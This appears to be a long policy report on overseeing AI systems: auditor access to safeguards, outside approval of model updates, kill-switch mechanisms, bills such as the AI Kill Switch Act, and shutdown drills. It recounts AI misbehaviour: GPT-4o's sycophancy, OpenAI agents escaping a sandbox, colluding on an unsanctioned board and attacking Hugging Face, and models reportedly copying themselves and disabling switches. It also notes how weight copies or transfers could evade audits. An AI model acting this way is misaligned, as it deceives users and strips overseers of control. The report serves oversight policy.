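Publication is a poor remedy for a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, because the details could help an attacker. A careful auditor would withhold them until the fix was in place.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Even Anthropic's own tests at first failed to show that one added line in Claude Code's system prompt made the product worse. An outsider would usually know less about how the parts of such a system affect each other. The investigators at OpenAI struggled to understand the records of one incident in the time they had. An auditor could safely make some simple changes, such as restoring a filter switched off by mistake, but rewriting a classifier's rules takes much more knowledge.

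Even if all five premises are true, they do not show that the auditor should make the change. A regulator could instead order the developer to repair the fault by a deadline and fine it if it fails to do so. That would leave the repair to the people who know the system best. An order would be too slow only if the harm were likely to occur within days and the developer refused to act.

Auditors who change safeguards also risk losing their independence. If METR rewrote a monitor in March and tested it in June, it would be judging its own work and have a reason to overlook a mistake. A developer could have one organisation make repairs and another assess them. OpenAI did something similar when it chose Goodfire to help with training and Transluce to examine its tests. But so few organisations are qualified that the assessor may soon have to assess a competitor or former partner that it will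 need to work with again.

Liability is harder to settle. If an auditor tightens a filter and a hospital's software stops answering urgent questions, the hospital may blame the developer, the developer will blame the auditor, and an auditor that is a small nonprofit could not pay for the damage. Allowing auditors only to make safeguards stricter would not solve this, because strict safeguards have drawbacks too. Fable 5's earlier biology classifier, for example, diverted many questions that Anthropic later let the model answer. A law could protect auditors who act in good faith in a defined emergency, but lawmakers would also have to decide who compensates the hospital.

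Giving more people permission to change a system also gives intruders more accounts to steal. Suppose 20 employees can edit the production safeguards, and each account has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 9.5%, and adding six auditors raises it to about 12.2%. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed computers, activity logs and quick removal of access for embedded evaluators, all of which would lower the risk for each account. The developer could also limit auditors to a short list of stricter settings that its engineers had already tested, so that an intruder with a stolen auditor account could not make arbitrary changes. The intruder could still use those settings to disrupt the service.

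Repairs might slow down if the developer and the auditor were both working on the same filter. An engineer trying to stop an attack would first have to check that the auditor hadn't changed the rules in the past hour. The simplest solution is to let the auditor act only after the developer has missed an agreed deadline. The auditor would then rarely use this power, but would still have to keep up with a changing system well enough to use it safely at short notice.

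## Outside approval of updates before release

Advance approval requires an outside body to agree to a change before the developer releases it, to catch faults before they reach users. Alternatively, an outsider can audit the update process, checking how a company makes and tests its changes without ruling on each one, or the company can disclose changes after making them. Regulators of medical software and cars already combine these methods.

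### Medical software and changes agreed in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If the device uses AI software that the company retrains often, this could mean a new application for each retraining. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, so that one review can cover a set of future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

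Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its plan, the company says it will retrain the model once a year on images from new hospitals. It also specifies the test data and a pass mark: the model must find at least 92% of confirmed cases without raising more false alarms. FDA reviews the plan together with the product. If a retrained model later finds 93% of cases and meets the other criteria, the company can release it without asking FDA again. If the model finds only 91%, the plan does not cover its release. The company also could not use the plan to start detecting lung cancer, because a change under a plan must stay within the device's intended use.

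FDA's 2024 version of the guidance asks companies to limit a plan to a small number of specific, testable changes. The company should state how often it will make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same version. Changing the plan generally requires another FDA review. If a company departs from its plan, the law will generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale.

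FDA doesn't normally see the retrained model or its test results before release. The company produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own records. If the company later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has made, but FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. FDA also holds no signing key, so the company could technically install any update, and only the threat of legal action makes it follow the plan.

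This approach depends heavily on the pass marks. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests ten such models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40%. FDA could reduce this risk by approving only plans that limit the number of attempts.

US law also prevents unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for later products. Many companies get clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its new device with the version FDA authorised, not with a version the maker has since altered under the plan.

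### Cars and audited update systems

Under UN Regulation No. 156 (2021), a manufacturer must have a satisfactory system for managing software updates before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle that accepts them. A national approval authority checks whether the manufacturer can identify every software version, protect updates from tampering, and work out which vehicles and safety systems an update will affect. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can check the system again at any time and withdraw the certificate. The authority or a technical service also tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe.

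*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, calls this approach "audit based" and says the agency also conducts interviews. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new types of cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send updates that affect approved characteristics after registration.

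Once the manufacturer has its certificate, it classifies its own updates. If it improves the map display, it records the purpose, the systems affected and the successful tests, then sends the update. If it changes how the brakes work, it must assess whether the change affects the brakes' approval and whether the old test results still apply. It may then need the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The authority can ask for the records of any update, but it does not routinely inspect the code, and it holds no signing key. If the manufacturer wrongly classifies a brake update as minor, the authority may not find out until something goes wrong.

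The regulation does provide a way to link the software in a car to its approval, which outsiders lack for AI systems. A manufacturer can give the software covered by a particular approval an identification number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions covered by that number, along with data for checking them, such as hashes. The inspector still depends on the car to report the right number, so the manufacturer has to protect the number from alteration. The UN's vehicle regulation forum has since adopted amendments to the rules on these numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) and its record of the vote.

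### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act involves some advance planning but much less outside review. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

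The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

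The pneumonia company's yearly retraining would fit this idea well, but the FDA would have reviewed its plan. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. It could plan a change, judge the plan adequate and carry it out without an outsider seeing any of it. Independent assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification under other EU laws, including many medical devices.

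These rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved their start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they fit many updates poorly. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company modifying someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A new system prompt requires no training, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that the guidance leaves out many such changes to the parts around a model.

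### Deciding which AI updates need review

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies if a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability. The developer must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies if answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. The developer must update its documentation.
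- A component trigger applies to any change in a part such as the system prompt, a filter, routing or access to tools. The developer must disclose it within a fixed period.

| Change | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter, such as the retrained biology classifier on Fable 5 | Probably, if the safety tests include ordinary biology questions | Perhaps not, if few of the prompts concern biology | Yes |
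| New system prompt, such as Claude Code's 100-word limit | Only if a 3% drop on one evaluation exceeds the threshold | Probably, because many answers become shorter | Yes |
| Retrained model | If its scores or refusals change enough, or it gains a dangerous capability | Probably, because retraining tends to affect many answers | No, because weights are not on the list |

The last row has a gap. None of the triggers applies if a developer retrains a model and the new version behaves differently only in ways that neither set of tests measures. A simple remedy would be to add weights to the list of components, so the developer would at least have to disclose every retraining.

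Whether an update sets off the capability trigger also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose the trigger applies when the refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by five percentage points, and a developer makes ten updates that each lower it by one point. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, the rate can fall by ten points without a re-evaluation. A regulator could prevent this by requiring comparison with the last version that went through a full evaluation, much as new medical devices are compared under US law with the version the FDA authorised.

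A developer might also tune a model to pass the tests while its other behaviour gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. They also expect developers to resist fixed thresholds, which would raise their costs and expose them to more audits.

None of the triggers requires an outsider's permission, but a regulator could base an approval rule on them. The developer would run a short set of tests after every component change or retraining and would need outside approval only if the results activated the capability trigger. The rule would work only if the tests covered the right behaviour.

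### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published a detailed account on May 2. Its standard evaluations had looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which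 had been limiting sycophancy.

An outside approver who saw only the test results would have had good reason to approve the update. The testers' comments might have prompted more questions, but a regulator would find it hard to block a release over a few people's vague sense that something was wrong.

The added reward was probably the best clue. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a reviewer who knew about the reward could have asked for a sycophancy test. Researchers had published such tests by 2023. The reviewer would therefore have needed a description of the training changes as well as the scores, and the ability to run its own tests or the authority to demand them.

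A plan like the FDA's might have required OpenAI to describe the new reward, but its pass criteria would have caught the sycophancy only if someone had thought to include it. A process like the one for cars might have failed at the classification stage, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it might well have decided that the update didn't need approval.

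### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a small file meant to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique. The file required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. As a result, Falcon tried to read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's own checking software had let the file through because of a fault.

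The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many could not restart normally until someone deleted the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed procedures.

CrowdStrike submitted each new version of Falcon's main program to Microsoft's certification programme, a form of outside approval. But it could send out the smaller files, which changed what Falcon looked for, without a new certification. It also released the main program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but sent the smaller files to everyone at once. An AI regulator would create a similar gap if it approved model weights but let developers change filters and prompts without review.

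A staged release would have helped more than a lengthy review. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that later crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company could have seen the crashes within minutes and stopped the release. It has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

### The cost of waiting

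CrowdStrike sends such files quickly because attackers work quickly. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners had not installed the fix. The owners caused that delay, but a slow approval process for the fix would have left everyone exposed in the same way.

Whether a review is worth the wait depends on how likely it is to prevent a bad release and how much harm the existing flaw does in the meantime. Delaying a fix is worthwhile if

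$$p \times c \times H > d \times L$$

Here *p* is the chance that the fix is badly faulty, *c* is the chance that the review catches the fault, and *H* is the harm a faulty release would cause. The review takes *d* days, and each day without the fix causes harm *L*.

Suppose 1% of urgent fixes are badly faulty, the review catches half of those, and a faulty release does as much harm as leaving the original flaw open for 100 days. On average, the review then prevents as much harm as half a day's delay causes, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 12 hours. If attackers have not yet discovered the flaw, each day of delay might do a tenth as much harm, and a review of up to five days would be justified. An approver could therefore set different deadlines depending on whether attackers are already using the flaw. It would need some way to check claims of urgency, because a developer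 in a hurry has an incentive to call every update urgent.

### Staged release and provisional approval

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults like CrowdStrike's, which appear quickly and affect most of the systems that receive the update. It would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had already tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. To catch such a fault, the developer has to decide in advance to measure something other than user satisfaction, such as how often the model endorses a plainly bad plan.

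Staging can also undermine an urgent safeguard. If Anthropic installs a stronger biology filter for only 10% of accounts, a person seeking dangerous help can try another account and will usually reach the old filter, so the protection remains weak until the last group gets the update. CrowdStrike's staged updates differ because protecting 10% of its customers' computers makes those computers safer immediately. The developer could first run the new filter alongside the old one without letting it block anything, to see how many legitimate requests it would stop. That also takes time, though perhaps only an hour on a busy service.

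Provisional approval lets a developer release an urgent change immediately, subject to an outside decision within a few days. One way to enforce this on customers' servers is to use an emergency signature that expires unless an outside keyholder confirms it. Provisional approval would not have prevented CrowdStrike's crashes, because the update did its damage in little more than an hour. It would work better against a gradual harm like GPT-4o's sycophancy, if the approver used those days to run its own tests on the live system.

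If an emergency update expires because the approver misses the deadline, the old version automatically returns, along with the flaw that the developer was trying to fix. For a security fix, it may be safer to keep the change in place until the approver rejects it, and to penalise the developer if it misused the emergency route. Automatic expiry makes more sense for a new capability, because users can usually manage without it for a few more days.

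A regulator could also borrow from the FDA by agreeing in advance on a short list of emergency actions, such as tightening a filter, switching off a tool or restoring a version that has already passed review. OpenAI could then have restored the old GPT-4o immediately, though its new system prompt would have needed provisional approval. The list would have to exclude restoring old versions with known security flaws, which attackers could exploit again.

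All these options depend on being able to undo a bad change. The car regulation requires a vehicle to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed could do neither without help. OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o, and it controlled all the servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so approval has to come before publication. The developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for a few weeks, so that outsiders can test it while it can still be withdrawn.

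## Shutdown mechanisms and who may order their use

People use the term "kill switch" for at least seven different ways of stopping a running AI system, most of which leave something running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no actual red button exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers.

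### What each kind of shutdown leaves running

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to book freight. The agent has a login to the company's email and a key to its cloud account. It has also started a program on a rented server to check prices every hour. One morning the agent begins making bookings nobody asked for.

If staff end the agent's session, the model stops working on that task. The hourly program keeps running because it is ordinary software that doesn't need the model. If that program can also open new agent sessions, it will restart the agent within the hour.

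| Action | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One task | The agent's other sessions, its logins and any programs it has started |
| Revoking an account | All use of the model through that account | Other accounts, and keys the agent has created at other companies |
| Disabling a tool | One way of acting, such as sending email | The model and its remaining tools |
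| Rolling back a version | The newest weights or settings | An older version, which may lack later security fixes |
| Stopping inference (running the model to produce output) | All answers and actions from the model on those servers | Copies on other servers, and programs the model has started |
| Cutting power | Everything on those machines | Copies and programs elsewhere |
| Deleting weights | Any restart from the deleted files | Backups, stolen or published copies, and programs already started |

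The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC advises organisations to run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agents can reach, and to make sure they can always "pull the plug" immediately. It also advises them to make it easy for other companies to tell whose agent is contacting them.

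The NCSC also advises cutting an agent's access to the network and the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It treats the agent's credentials and open sessions as part of the "blast radius", the area a failure can damage. The shipping company would therefore have to cancel the email login and the cloud key as well as stop the model. It should probably cut the network connection first, because an agent that is still online could use the cloud key to create a second key before staff cancel the first.

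Preparation makes stopping an agent much quicker. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that agents need credentials that expire and an identity separate from any engineer's account. Parikh also said that someone must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting".

The more drastic actions can destroy evidence. Cutting power erases whatever the machines held only in memory, and deleting the weights prevents investigators from running the model again to find out why it misbehaved.

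### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, closing both models to customers but keeping the weights. The US Commerce Department had issued an order under export law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, calls this use of the law awkward. The department was concerned about the models' hacking ability, but its order was about users' nationality.

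Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. An ordinary account might show little more than an email address and a payment card, and a business account might serve employees from dozens of countries. If a million foreign nationals had tried to use the models, a check that stopped 99% of them would still have let through 10,000, each a possible breach of the order. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone.

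A developer that had already verified its users' identities could have kept its American customers connected. But it would then hold sensitive records about all its users just to be able to obey an order it may never receive, which is a serious drawback.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Restarting depended on evidence about one safeguard, which both sides could test. An order prompted by a less specific concern might be much harder to end.

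The episode is good evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn from all its customers if the developer cooperates. It provides little evidence about whether a runaway system could be shut down, because although people had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, neither model was resisting control, and nobody had to find stray copies or cancel an agent's credentials. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't necessarily stop the developer from running it internally, and the next incident began during internal use.

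### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Lieu's office identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and took steps to contain them.

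Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that week that the agents were trying to get the answer sheets for their test. METR's investigation in August concluded instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. By its count, about 700 of them joined the attack, so ending one agent's session would have made little difference.

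OpenAI controlled the servers on which these agents ran, so it could have stopped inference, but it had no timely warning that it should. Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

The NCSC's advice about identifying agents addresses this delay. If the traffic had carried OpenAI's name, Hugging Face could have contacted the company as soon as it noticed the intrusion. But traffic is labelled only if it passes through the equipment that adds the label, and agents that escape a sandbox may find a route that avoids that equipment. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

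### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a text dated July 13, the secretary of homeland security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules for large developers. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to

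- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't oblige the secretary to adopt any of them.

The secretary could order any of the four actions after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds: a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down; it hides a capability or action from a monitor; it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend; or there is a loss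 of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would have no switch of its own or direct access to the servers. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm to the secretary that it had complied.

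Once the company confirms that it has complied, the secretary must verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This is one of the bill's best features, because the government doesn't have to take the company's word. But the bill requires no drill or inspection beforehand, so the first test of a shutdown mechanism could come during an emergency.

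The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

**Penalties.** Breaking the general rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company earning $500 million a year from its system, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue. For one earning $50 billion, it is about 15% of daily revenue, which might not be enough to make it switch off its main product. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

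A clause near the end of the bill weakens these penalties. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency could argue that it owed no penalty if it repaired the mechanism within a month. Lawmakers could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the clause, or by limiting it to defects found in drills, which would give companies a reason to look for them.

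### Systems and incidents the bill could miss

The bill covers a company only if it operates a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, offers that system to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

A developer that only publishes open weights runs no service, so it falls outside the definition. A large host that sells access to the same model might qualify, and the secretary could order it to stop, but everyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release their weights. An updated definition could bring publishers under the law, but they would still have no way to switch off other people's copies.

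A system that a company uses only internally also appears to fall outside the bill, however powerful it is, because the company doesn't offer it to anyone else. The revenue condition may exempt new models too. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means that particular system, Anthropic would not have been covered for Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. New models would not be exempt for this reason if the phrase means a company's AI systems in general. The secretary's annual update could settle which meaning applies.

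The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", presumably so that developers can provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a shutdown order. The sponsors say the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack, but Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that it would not cover a repeat, because the attack began in an evaluation.

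The text can be read either way. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of OpenAI's test environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", and a developer could argue that agents pursuing a test's objective were still being tested. A court might need weeks to decide, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. One more sentence could resolve the doubt by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

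The sponsors' other example, Fable 5, is an even worse match for their bill. They say that the government had to fall back on export law in that case, and that their bill would deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails". But a report that someone can get past a filter is not one of the bill's four covered incidents. The government would have needed export law again unless it could show that one of those incidents had also happened.

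### California's plan and the rival federal bills

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that his executive order of September 2026 did not require a kill switch either. The order gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law.

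Their report proposes that, before any emergency, developers demonstrate they can shut down their models. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the requirement as "verified risk-containment protocols". According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the report, developers would work with cloud companies on procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these procedures periodically and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

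The plan covers training as well as released products, so it would do more than the federal bill about incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The federal bill would allow 15 days, so if OpenAI had taken all of that time after its discovery on July 20, Homeland Security would have received the report on August 4, more than three weeks after the attack began.

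Under a California proposal, state officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. According to CalMatters, the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its system.

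California's officials could act before any harm occurred, whereas the federal secretary would have to wait for a covered incident. Acting earlier could save lives, but it relies on a prediction, which is easier to distort than a count of deaths for someone who wants to misuse the power. Officials would have to show their evidence to a judge, which gives some protection against misuse.

The report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable. Its recommendations are not binding, and California currently has no such shutdown power. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

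Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported on September 15 that Congress had no timetable for a vote. The next day Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan study committee instead. Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. Paul's objection blocked unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill.

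| Measure | Who decides on a shutdown | What must have happened | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident | Introduced July 23; under consideration in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Left to the company | Fast-track request blocked September 16 |
| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict development | A company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; under consideration in mid-September |
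| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Published in November; no legal force |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described Congress in mid-September as unlikely to do anything substantive soon, because the House was about to leave until after the November elections. Of the federal bills in the table, the Frontier Act applies most clearly to systems a company has not released, since it covers development. In Britain, the minister for AI expects new protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but he has emphasised incident reporting rather than a power to order shutdowns.

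### How an outsider could check a shutdown

A shutdown drill gives a regulator better evidence than a written plan, which the developer may never have tried. In a drill, the developer stops a limited part of its live service, such as the servers in one region, at a time an auditor chooses. The auditor starts a clock when she gives the order and keeps sending requests, from accounts the developer can't recognise, until the answers stop.

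Someone testing a shutdown should time each stage separately. Staff may need 20 minutes to confirm that the order is genuine and only two minutes to stop inference. In that case, an agreed way to authenticate orders would help much more than faster software. The tester should also record when the agents' credentials stop working, and check again some hours later, because a scheduled program may start after staff have left.

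A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. If a mechanism fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in *n* independent drills is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 12 monthly drills without a failure, an auditor could be 95% confident only that the mechanism's failure rate is no higher than about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure. Developers could reach that number by automatically testing small groups of servers every day, though such tests would not show whether staff could carry out an order to shut down the whole system.

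Larger services are harder to shut down on time. Suppose a service runs on 40 groups of servers, and each has an independent 98% chance of stopping within ten minutes. The chance that all 40 stop in time is only about 45%. An auditor who watched a single group would probably see it succeed and could easily become too confident that the whole service would stop in time.

Even a perfect drill covers only the copies the developer knows about. The developer could keep an inventory listing the location, hash and custodian of every copy of the weights, including backups. The auditor could check it by inspecting servers at random, but if one server in 1,000 held an unlisted copy, inspecting 300 would give her only about a 26% chance of finding one. Records of outgoing traffic may be more useful, since weights are large. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than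 two hours, and the transfer should stand out unless someone slows it down or hides it in ordinary traffic.

Telemetry, meaning automatic readings of what machines are doing, is more convincing when it comes from someone other than the developer. A data centre's owner could report electricity use and network traffic to the auditor. A sharp fall in both would support the developer's claim to have stopped inference. If the developer moved other work onto the same servers, electricity use might not fall, and the auditor would need attestation to find out what the servers were running. These readings would not cover undisclosed servers.

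Drills with a cooperative system also reveal little about one that resists shutdown. Semafor reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. In Lieu's press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute describes similar attempts to evade oversight in controlled tests. An auditor could use a drill to test for such attempts by giving an agent an unfinished task, letting it learn that it will be shut down, and watching whether it interferes. She would need a secure sandbox, because OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox during a test.

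### Misuse, attack and disruption

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike or suppress a model whose answers annoy them. The AI Kill Switch Act limits this by requiring orders to be proportionate and allowing judicial review. But its definition of losing control sets no minimum harm. Read literally, the definition might cover a customer-service agent that pursued an unintended goal of giving refunds. The official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal, and could reject it by not replying.

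The bill sets no expiry date for orders. The secretary would have to report the reasons for an order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, and it exempts the company's nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws. California's requirement to withdraw an order once the danger has passed is better, and an automatic limit would be stronger still. If an order lapsed after 72 hours unless a court extended it, the government could still act immediately but would soon have to defend its evidence before an independent judge.

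Kennedy's approach avoids the risk of government misuse by leaving the decision to the company, but the company would lose revenue and might lose customers to competitors whenever it shut down its system. Fear of misuse is therefore a better argument for quick judicial review than for denying the government any power to order a shutdown.

A shutdown mechanism is also a target, because someone who stole the means to operate it could stop a service that thousands of businesses use. Suppose five people can each trigger a shutdown, and each has an independent 1% chance of having their credentials stolen in a year. If one person can act alone, the chance that a thief could trigger a shutdown is about 4.9% a year. If any two must agree, it falls to about 0.1%. If each of the five can respond within ten minutes 90% of the time, at least two will be available in more than 99.9% of emergencies, so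 requiring a second approval would rarely delay a shutdown beyond ten minutes.

Restarting an AI system should probably take more approvals than stopping it. People usually notice a mistaken shutdown at once, whereas restarting a dangerous system too early may undo the whole response. The shutdown mechanism also has to run on separate machines and accounts from the AI system, so that an agent with access to the production servers can't alter it.

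The strongest objection to frequent shutdowns is disruption. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on a model, and Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. A hospital can manage for a day without software that only suggests wording for letters, but stopping software that checks for dangerous drug combinations without a replacement could injure patients, unless pharmacists are ready to take over the checks.

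The federal bill would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it lists switching to a backup or earlier version as one of the measures. A backup helps only if it can handle the load. If an older model has enough servers for a tenth of the customers and all of them switch to it at once, most will get no answer. Developers could reserve that capacity for hospitals and other essential services, and use the same drills to test whether those customers' software switches over.

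## Proving that a vendor keeps no control

Some customers want proof that the company that sold them an AI model can't switch it off. In two US courts in 2026, Anthropic had to defend its claim that it had no such power. Its opponent was the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### What each side claimed

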